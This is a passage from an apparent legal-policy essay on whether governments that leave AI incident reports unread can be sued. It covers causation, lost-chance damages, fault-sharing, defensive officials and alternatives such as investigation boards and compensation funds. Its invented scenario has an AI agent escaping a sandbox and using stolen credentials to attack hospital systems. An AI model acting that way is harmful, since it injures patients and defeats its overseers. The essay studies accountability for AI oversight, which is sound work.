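If no report existed because the office never sought one, *Varig* bars a claim that the office should have demanded the developer's logs, because that claim is about how closely to supervise. The one exception comes from the FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, which gives the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to set up a channel for incident reports. If she missed that deadline and the developer had nowhere to send its report, she would have broken a duty with a fixed date, and the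 government would struggle to call that a policy choice. The bill also requires large developers to send a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months, and the Under Secretary must review those too, but it doesn't require anyone to follow up if a summary fails to arrive.

Finally, suppose that the developer's licensed private monitor knew about the stolen credentials and missed its 72-hour deadline for referring the danger to the Secretary of Commerce. The government could not have ignored a referral it never received, so the patients would sue the monitor instead. But the monitor's duty to refer and its immunity both depend on there being a *catastrophic* risk. The monitor would claim immunity if the danger was grave enough to require a referral, and it would have had no deadline to miss if the danger was less serious. The patients could win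 only by proving wilful misconduct, unless they found some other careless act to sue over.

### How much of the harm the delay caused

Even if the patients succeed on all these points, they still have to show that the three weeks made a difference. The usual test is whether the harm would more likely than not have been avoided if the office had acted properly.

Suppose that with the delay there was a 30% chance of a harmful attack, and that prompt action would have cut the chance to 12%. Picture a hundred hospital groups in the same position. With the delay, thirty suffer an attack. With prompt action, twelve do. So eighteen of the thirty attacks happened because of the delay:

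(30 − 12) ÷ 30 = 60%

The patients pass the test and recover their whole loss. If prompt action would have cut the chance only to 20%, the share would be (30 − 20) ÷ 30, or 33%, and they would recover nothing. The dividing line is 15%, because prompt action has to more than halve the risk. The court already knows that this hospital group is one of the thirty that were harmed, so the 18-point drop should be measured against 30, not 100. Measuring it against 100 would wrongly suggest that the delay probably made no difference.

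The calculation assumes that a warning never causes an attack that would not otherwise have happened. If warnings sometimes do, for instance because a hurried password change creates another vulnerability, the share due to the delay would be at least as high.

Nobody could observe a figure like 12% directly. An expert would have to build it from smaller estimates, such as these:

- a 90% chance that an official who read the report would have warned the hospitals;
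- an 80% chance that they would then have changed the credentials in time;
- a five-in-six chance that the change would have stopped the agent.

Multiplying these probabilities gives a 60% chance that reading the report would have prevented the attack. If the official would have sounded the alarm only half the time, that chance drops to 33%, with the other figures unchanged. On these figures, the patients must show a better than 75% chance that he would have sounded the alarm to prove that reading the report would more likely than not have prevented the attack.

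The word "may" in a statute can therefore defeat a claim in two ways. It protects the choice not to warn, and it lets the government argue that the official might have read the report and done nothing. If the statute required a warning, a judge would normally assume that the official would have obeyed. The first estimate would then become 100%, and the share due to the delay would rise to 67%.

An extra causal step can also defeat a claim. If the Under Secretary had never set up a reporting channel, the patients would have to show that the developer would have used one. If the probability of that is 80%, the 60% probability falls to 48%, which is below half, so they would lose even though she broke the clearest duty in the bill.

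These numbers are guesses, and a few points either way could change the outcome. But AI incidents may allow better evidence of causation than most other cases. Investigators can check the logs to see whether the agent got in with the credentials listed in the report. Experts could also rerun the agent many times in a copy of the hospital's network, with the credentials changed, and count how often it still got through. The developer would control much of that evidence, and a rerun would never match the original conditions exactly, but no comparable test is possible for children who grew up in Flint.

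### Paying for a lost chance

Some courts soften the all-or-nothing rule by treating the lost chance itself as the injury. They have mostly done so for patients whose doctors were slow to diagnose them. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed such a claim over a late diagnosis of stomach cancer, but limited its ruling to medical malpractice. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay had cut a man's chance of surviving cancer for ten years from 42% to 25%, and the House of Lords refused him damages for that loss by three to two. A California appeals court has also rejected this approach. French courts accept it much more readily, including in claims against public hospitals.

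Suppose the forty patients lost $30 million and the share due to the delay is 33%. A court could value the lost chance by awarding that share, $10 million. Under *Matsuyama*, it would instead multiply the full loss by the drop in the hospitals' chance of escaping harm. That chance would have been 80% with prompt action and was 70% after the delay, so the patients would get 10% of their loss, or $3 million.

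The $10 million figure fits the harm better. The delay causes ten extra attacks across the hundred hospital groups, at a total cost of $300 million. Paying each of the thirty victim groups $10 million comes to that amount, while paying each $3 million comes to only $90 million.

An American court would probably not extend either method to an AI monitor, because a doctor takes on a particular patient and is paid to protect her chances, whereas the office does not know who these forty people are. The European Court of Human Rights requires a weaker causal link. In *E and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2002), about children whom social workers had failed to protect from abuse, it asked only whether reasonable measures would have had a "real prospect" of changing the outcome. Cutting the risk from 30% to 20% might well meet that test, although the court's awards are small.

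### Dividing the loss with the developer

If a court finds the office liable, it then has to compare the office's fault with the developer's, which is a separate question from causation. The 60% figure means that the delay was probably a cause of the attack, not that the office was 60% to blame.

In *Holcombe*, the judge gave the Air Force the largest share of responsibility because nobody else knew as much about the gunman. In the invented case, the developer knew everything in the report, built the agent and could have called the hospitals, so assigning the office 20% would be realistic, and perhaps a little harsh.

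The cost of that 20% depends on which state's law applies. Suppose $20 million of the $30 million is for medical bills and lost earnings, $10 million is for pain and suffering, and the developer is bankrupt.

| Rule | What the office pays |
|---|---|
| Each wrongdoer is liable for the whole loss | $30 million |
| Each is liable only for its own share | $6 million |
| California: the whole of the financial loss, but only its own share of pain and suffering | $22 million |

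New York has a rule similar to California's for most defendants who are no more than half to blame. Texas generally makes a defendant pay only its own share unless that share exceeds 50%, so the Air Force, at 60%, could have to pay more than its share.

If the developer is solvent, the office can usually recover the other 80% from it. A developer that the patients sued alone could also try to make the government pay part of the damages, because the Supreme Court has let defendants seek contribution from the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act since 1951. The developer would also have to overcome the discretionary function exception.

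### Wording that would change the results

Most of these outcomes depend on a few words, which a legislature could alter.

| Situation | What defeats or weakens the claim | Wording that would help the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Unread report, federal | No deadline for review | "shall open and assess each report within two working days" |
| Unread report, California | The definition of an incident; no deadline | Loss of control counts "whether or not injury results", plus the same deadline |
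| Unread report, New York | No special duty | "A person injured by a breach of this duty may recover damages from the state" |
| Unread report, EU | Article 55 sets no task; the rule may protect only the public at large | The AI Office "shall respond within seven days", and people at risk "have a right" to that response |
| Report read, nothing done | The choice whether to warn | "shall notify any organisation that the report identifies as at risk within 24 hours" |
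| No report sought | No duty to look | "shall inspect each developer's incident logs every month" |
| Private monitor's missed referral | Immunity | The immunity "does not apply to a failure to make a required referral" |
| Bankrupt developer | Nothing; here the state bears the risk | To protect the state instead: its liability "shall not exceed its share of fault" |

The duty to notify within 24 hours would do the most good, since it settles whether officials had a policy choice and makes causation easier to prove. It would need an exception to the secrecy rules, or officials might worry that phoning the hospitals to warn them would break those rules.

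## Whether damages improve monitoring more than other forms of accountability

If a legislature changed its AI law so that victims could win damages from the government, it would still need to know whether those awards made anyone safer. Supporters expect an agency to read incident reports sooner if it might have to pay damages. Opponents expect it to raise false alarms and act to protect itself from blame. Researchers have looked for these effects among financial supervisors, procurement officials and police forces, but the evidence is limited and conflicting. Nobody seems to have studied them in an agency that monitors AI.

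### Careful officials and defensive ones

Financial supervisors are a good comparison, because they too watch private companies from outside. Senior supervisors from 27 EU countries answered a 2013 survey about liability. Of the 119 respondents, 105 believed their organisation could be held liable, and most of them rated the effect on their work as neutral or positive. Supervisors who thought the law limited their organisation's liability gave much the same answers as those who did not. If immunity made supervisors bolder, the two groups should have differed.

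The survey measured opinions, though, and few officials would admit to fearing lawsuits. The response rate was also fairly low. In earlier interviews, Dutch supervisors, who were then liable for ordinary negligence, gave no sign of defensive conduct and did not ask for protection. The Netherlands still limited their liability to gross negligence or bad faith in 2012.

*L'amministrazione si difende* (Battini and Decarolis 2019) cites a survey of 950 managers in a German public administration, who said that about a quarter of their ten most important decisions in the previous year had been defensive. But managers can act defensively to avoid blame from a boss or a newspaper, so the survey doesn't show that lawsuits were the cause.

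Italy's Court of Auditors can make officials personally repay losses that they cause the state through gross negligence, and since 2008 public bodies have not been allowed to insure them against this. Many officials buy their own insurance, mostly for €200 to €700 a year. Battini and Decarolis found that when the court's regional sections held officials liable over public contracts more often, building projects waited slightly longer between a finished design and a call for tenders.

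Individual cases can be much worse than the average. In Genoa, a losing bidder challenged the contract for works to stop the Bisagno river from flooding. The court let the works continue, but the commissioner in charge stopped them for about three years because he feared he would have to repay the bidder's compensation himself if the contract award later proved unlawful.

An American official who ignored an AI incident report would not face that risk, because the government would pay. Even police officers, whom people can sue personally, hardly ever pay. The law professor Joanna Schwartz found that officers in 44 large American police forces paid about 0.02% of the money that claimants won in civil rights cases between 2006 and 2011. Schwartz had earlier found that police departments seldom gathered useful information about the lawsuits against them. The few departments that gathered it learned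 of problems their own systems had missed, so an agency may learn from a lawsuit only if someone there studies it.

The best-known stories about defensive behaviour concern doctors. The legal scholar Gijs van Dijck reviewed the studies of defensive medicine, judged the evidence weak, and concluded that the concern exists mainly in physicians' minds. *The Public Management of Liability Risks*, an English study of public bodies, similarly describes claims about a "compensation culture" as somewhat inflated, although the anxiety persists.

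The English Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in 2008 that public bodies should generally be liable for their distinctively public work only for "serious fault". It could not work out what this would cost because nobody had collected proper figures on the compensation public bodies already paid. The government opposed the plan, and the commission dropped it in 2010.

De Mot and Faure (2014), in *Public Authority Liability and the Chilling Effect*, note that some studies find defensive behaviour and others do not. They attribute these mixed findings partly to the lack of a theory about when to expect such behaviour, and they propose one that fits AI monitors fairly well.

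### Why over-caution is more likely with shutdowns than with unread reports

In *State Liability*, De Mot and Faure start with a private person who can buy units of care at €100 each. Four units cost €400 and leave expected accident costs of €2,300, for a total of €2,700. A fifth unit would prevent only another €50 of harm, so four is the best level.

Suppose that courts mistakenly demand five units of care. Taking five costs €500 and avoids liability, while taking four costs €400 plus an expected €2,300 in damages, so a person will take five. If courts mistakenly demand only three, dropping to that level saves him just €100. Uncertainty about the standard therefore pushes people towards too much care, because falling just short of it costs far more than overshooting.

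A private person pays for an unnecessary fifth unit of precaution, but a safety inspector can make the inspected company pay for it, so the cost does not deter him. An official who could shut down a frontier model would be in the same position, because a needless order would cost the developer and its customers a great deal and the official's agency very little.

Reading a report is different, because it takes the agency's own staff time, which the agency can't shift to a developer. The theory therefore gives a reason to protect agencies from liability for shutdown decisions, but almost none to protect them for leaving reports unread. Courts in some countries already draw roughly this distinction. In *Discretion and the Economics of Defensive Behaviour by Public Bodies* (2016), De Mot and Faure found that French and German law, and to a lesser extent English law, mostly grant immunity where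 decisions are uncertain and often refuse it where a law specifies the precise action.

Damages may not make an agency more careful, because agencies do not seek profits and a politician may have left office long before a court rules. The Flint litigation, for example, is still going more than a decade after the city switched its water source. De Mot and Faure reply that civil servants stay longer than politicians and care about their budgets and reputations. That is plausible, but they concede that evidence to confirm or refute it is lacking.

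### What happened when auditors' liability changed

The evidence about private monitors is better, because auditors work to fairly standard rules and legislatures have changed their liability several times. In 1995 the US Congress made it harder to sue over misleading company accounts. Marshall Geiger and K. Raghunandan later studied companies that had gone bankrupt and found that their auditors were less likely to have warned of possible bankruptcy after the change than before it.

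Ramgopal Venkataraman and colleagues studied American auditors, who face stricter liability when a company first sells shares to the public. They found that accounts audited for those sales were more cautious than accounts for later years, and that audit fees were higher. In Britain, by contrast, Clive Lennox and Bing Li found no fall in audit quality after firms changed their legal form to protect partners' personal assets, so a firm's own exposure to lawsuits seems to matter more than its partners' personal exposure.

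This counts against the near-total immunity that the FRONTIER bill would give licensed monitors for catastrophic losses. An evaluator, like an auditor, pays damages out of its own money or its insurance. But an audit firm has many clients, and enough of them fail for researchers to check its warnings. AI catastrophes should be too rare for researchers to check an evaluator's warnings in the same way.

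These results are weaker evidence about public agencies, which cannot raise their fees to cover a bigger risk and do not go out of business if they lose a lawsuit.

### Whether liability discourages people from looking

A monitor depends on what developers tell it, and lawsuits may lead developers to disclose less. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that when a developer studies its models' dangers, it also creates evidence that people could use to sue it. A test result can help prove that the model caused an injury. An internal memo can prove that the company knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages on top of compensation.

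OpenAI's staff traced the alert of 27 June to a test run and then let it pass. If the agents had gone on to injure someone, the record of this would have been the claimant's best evidence. A company with a worse alarm system would have had no such record. It could still be negligent for having a bad alarm, but that would be harder to prove.

Ramakrishnan accepts that makers of other dangerous products have the same incentive. He thinks it matters more for AI because developers hold so much of the expertise, and society relies on them to discover risks that nobody yet understands. He would consider extra damages against a developer that failed to look for a harmful incident or disclose it, or that hired no credible outside evaluator. But he doubts any change to liability would be enough, and he wants regulators or independent experts to have the power to check.

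His argument is about developers, but it also applies to agencies. As in the Flint cases, an agency that looks for problems may acquire knowledge that someone later uses against it. Damages for broken duties could therefore lead agencies to respond promptly to the reports they receive but avoid looking for problems themselves. The best remedy is probably to make looking for problems a duty as well.

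Aviation deals with this problem by protecting the report rather than the conduct. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and it removes their names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The programme does not cover crimes or accidents, and passengers can still sue the airline.

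This would be harder to copy for AI. Thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, so removing the name from a report hides who filed it. But there are only roughly five leading AI developers, so anyone in the industry could guess which company's agents had escaped. Confidentiality would protect individual engineers better than companies.

A legislature could bar claimants from using an incident report as evidence but let them obtain the underlying logs. Under that rule, a developer would gain nothing in court by hiding an incident from the authorities. The developer might still keep fewer logs, so the law would also have to specify what developers must record.

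### How the alternatives compare

Elections are the weakest alternative to damages. As De Mot and Faure point out, accidents may be infrequent, voters often know little about them, and the victims may have little political power. One patient's death after the government failed to read an incident report would not decide an election, though an AI disaster that killed hundreds could.

| Method | Does it compensate victims? | Does it prevent the next failure? | Does it bring out the facts? |
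|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | Yes, if they prove duty, fault and causation | Uncertain | Often, but slowly, and a settlement may come first |
| Court order to act | No | Yes, for a specific overdue task | Seldom |
| Investigation board | No | Often, through recommendations | Yes, if it can demand evidence |
| Public auditor | No | Sometimes | Yes, about the agency |
| Ombudsman | Sometimes, by recommendation | Sometimes | Yes, after a complaint |
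| British candour bill | No | Indirectly | Yes, once an inquiry or inquest begins |
| Compensation fund | Yes, without proof of fault | Only if contributions depend on safety | Not unless the law adds a duty to report |

### Orders to act

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the US Food and Drug Administration to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law unless the statute gives the agency guidelines to follow. Under the FRONTIER bill, a hospital could therefore do little if the Secretary of Commerce refused to issue an emergency order.

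In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), a statute did require the agency to manage certain land so as not to impair its suitability as wilderness, and campaigners said that off-road vehicles were ruining it. The Court unanimously refused to intervene, holding that judges can compel only a "discrete" action that the law requires, not general compliance with a broad goal.

A duty to set up a reporting channel within 180 days would pass that test easily. A duty to review a particular report might pass, but the government could argue that reading a document is not an "agency action", which the statute defines as things like rules, orders and licences. In California, a claimant would instead ask a state court for a writ of mandate, an order to perform a clear legal duty. The claimant could reasonably argue that reading a report is such a duty.

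In the EU, Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a claim against an institution that unlawfully fails to act. The claimant must first call on the institution to act and then give it two months to define its position. A clear refusal usually ends the claim, though the claimant may be able to challenge the refusal separately. Private claimants can complain only about a failure to address a binding act to them.

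Member states can do more, because they can sue the Commission for missing a deadline. The Commission had until December 2013 to adopt criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. When it failed to do so, Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court ruled against the Commission two years after the deadline. A member state might have brought a similar case over the late guidance on AI incident reports, though the Commission published a draft within two months of that deadline.

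Court orders are also slow. In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency agreed to reconsider its standards for lead in paint and dust. It had proposed nothing by December 2017, when a federal appeals court gave it 90 days to do so. An AI agent with stolen passwords may need only an afternoon to cause harm. And because the reports are secret, a hospital would rarely know there was one to sue over. Orders are useful for making an agency build its reporting system and publish its summaries on time, but they are of little use in an emergency.

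### Investigators and auditors

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter collided with a passenger jet near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reported in March that aviation data from before the crash showed 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport since October 2021. In 85 of them, the aircraft came extremely close. The regulator had received these warnings but had not acted on the pattern. People worry that AI monitors will fail in much the same way.

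The board recommended restrictions on helicopters near the airport, and the government adopted them within days. In the families' lawsuit, the government admitted in December that its negligence had helped to cause the crash. The investigation had changed practice about nine months earlier, but only the lawsuit could compensate anyone.

The NTSB can demand evidence, and the Department of Transportation must answer its recommendations within 90 days but need not accept them. Federal law keeps the board's reports out of damages suits, so the board can be frank about causes without deciding who pays. Claimants can generally still use the facts its investigators collect.

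The Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, under an executive order, to do the same for computer security. In 2024 the board published a harsh report on an intrusion into Microsoft's email service, which it said Microsoft could have prevented. But it could not compel anyone to give evidence, and no statute protected it. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dissolved the board by memo while it was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

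A statute would not fully protect an AI investigation board from the president. The president dismissed an NTSB member in 2025, but the NTSB kept operating because only Congress can abolish it. An AI board would also have to be independent of the agency that receives incident reports, since it might have to investigate that agency.

Auditors and inspectors general can do part of this work without waiting for a new board. The Madoff case is a fairly strong example for opponents of damages, because the Securities and Exchange Commission set up a central office and database for tips after its inspector general's report, although the victims' lawsuits failed. But lawsuits have also changed agencies. For example, the vaccine regulator dropped its statistical table after a judge criticised it.

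### Ombudsmen and Britain's candour bill

An ombudsman investigates complaints of bad administration and can recommend a remedy, but usually cannot impose one. In 2008 Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman found ten instances of maladministration in the supervision of Equitable Life, an insurer that had nearly collapsed. The government first resisted the findings, but after years of political pressure it set aside about £1.5 billion for policyholders. That was well short of their estimated losses, but probably far more than a negligence suit would have won. The money depended on that political pressure, and a single family would have much less leverage than a million policyholders.

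Britain may soon punish officials who hide their mistakes. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill grew out of the 1989 disaster at Hillsborough football stadium, where 97 Liverpool supporters died after a crush. The police covered up their errors and blamed the fans (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). The House of Commons approved the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026. It was still before Parliament in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page, which lists a House of Lords text of 21 October as current.

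The Public Office (Accountability) Bill would require public bodies and officials to give relevant information to an inquiry or a coroner without waiting for a request. Anyone who broke this duty to obstruct the investigation could go to prison for up to two years, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). The duty would also cover some private contractors, which could include a laboratory that read incident reports for a British agency if its work had a significant effect on the public.

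If the hospital patient had died in England, her family would get free legal representation at any inquest in which the AI office was an interested party. The office would have to disclose the report it had left unread. The coroner could not award damages or decide who was civilly liable, but the family could use what they learned in a human rights claim. A coroner who sees a risk of further deaths must report it to whoever can reduce it, and the recipient has 56 days to reply.

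The main limit of the duty to assist is that it applies to inquiries, inquests and similar investigations, which examine past events, so it would not make the office warn a hospital before an attack. The government plans to extend the duty to major health and safety investigations and some ombudsman investigations, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*, but those do too. Each public body would need a code of ethics that expected candour in everyday work, though breaking the code would normally lead to discipline rather than prosecution.

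The bill also creates an offence of breaching a duty to prevent death or serious injury, with a maximum of fourteen years in prison. It is meant for people such as firefighters and police officers, whose jobs inherently involve protecting others. The Ministry of Justice says the offence excludes honest mistakes. An official who forgot to check an inbox would almost certainly not be guilty.

### Compensation without proof of fault

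A fund can pay the patient's family even if no official did anything wrong. Since 1988 the US government has run one for people injured by vaccines, financed by a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against. It has paid more than $5 billion. Claimants have to prove that the vaccine caused their injury unless the injury is listed in the fund's table and appeared within the period given there.

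An AI fund could use a similar table. If an agent got into a hospital's drug-dispensing system and patients received wrong doses within the next two days, the fund could presume that the agent was responsible. Drafting the table would be difficult because next year's agents may do harm in ways nobody has listed, whereas vaccines are fairly stable products with known side effects.

The tax that funds vaccine injury compensation in the US does little for safety, since a manufacturer pays the same rate however carefully it makes a batch. But the 1986 law that created the compensation programme also required doctors to report certain injuries, which helps officials notice new dangers. An AI fund that only paid compensation would leave the government monitor free to keep ignoring incident reports.

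The American scheme for nuclear accidents gives companies a reason to watch one another. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, until the total, including the insurance, reaches about $16 billion. For the most serious accidents, operators give up the right to argue that they were not at fault. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants.

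If five large AI developers shared a $10 billion pool, each would pay up to $2 billion after a disaster. They could probably afford that, and each would have a strong interest in the security of the others' sandboxes. The scheme would work less well if the disaster also wrecked the whole industry's finances, so developers should pay at least part of the money in advance.

De Mot and Faure acknowledge that a fund can compensate people more cheaply than lawsuits. But economists mostly value compensation for the incentives it creates, and a fund that developers finance gives a public monitor no incentive to monitor well. To create one, the fund would need to be paired with an investigation board or with a contribution from the state when its own agency was at fault.

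### What evidence would settle the disagreement

Italy has just limited how much officials must repay when they cause a loss through gross negligence, which should help show how liability affects their work. They will now repay at most 30% of the loss, and never more than twice their gross salary, according to LaPresse (2025). An official on €50,000 who carelessly cost the state €1 million would therefore owe no more than €100,000. Projects should speed up if fear of liability was delaying them, especially in regions where officials were most often held liable, and waste should increase if liability was preventing it. But researchers would struggle to separate the effects of the cap from those of another change in the reform, which makes insurance compulsory for officials who manage public money, according to DLA Piper.

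A closer test may begin in the United States on 1 January 2027, when California, New York and Illinois will have similar duties to review AI incident reports but quite different rules on suing the state. Researchers could compare how long each office takes to open a report, how often it warns someone and how many warnings prove mistaken. They can do this only if the offices publish more than the law requires and Congress does not override the state laws first.

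There may be too few real incident reports to compare how state offices handle them. State auditors could instead send each office a series of invented reports, with its director's agreement. They would need about 60 test reports per office to distinguish one that opens 90% of reports within two days from one that opens 70%. Even then, the difference might come from staffing rather than liability. The most informative result would come from a state that changed its liability rule while the others kept theirs.

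If an office opened reports sooner after becoming liable, and issued no more mistaken warnings than before, opponents of damages would lose their main practical argument. If mistaken warnings rose sharply and the office opened reports no sooner, the opponents would be largely right. If nothing changed, supporters would have to justify damages on grounds of compensation and fairness.

The effect of damages on candour needs a separate test. If developers reported fewer near misses after a successful lawsuit, while independent evaluators with access to the developers' logs found as many as before, that would be good evidence for Ramakrishnan's worry and a strong reason to keep incident reports out of court. Nobody can run this test yet, because evaluators have no general right to see the logs.
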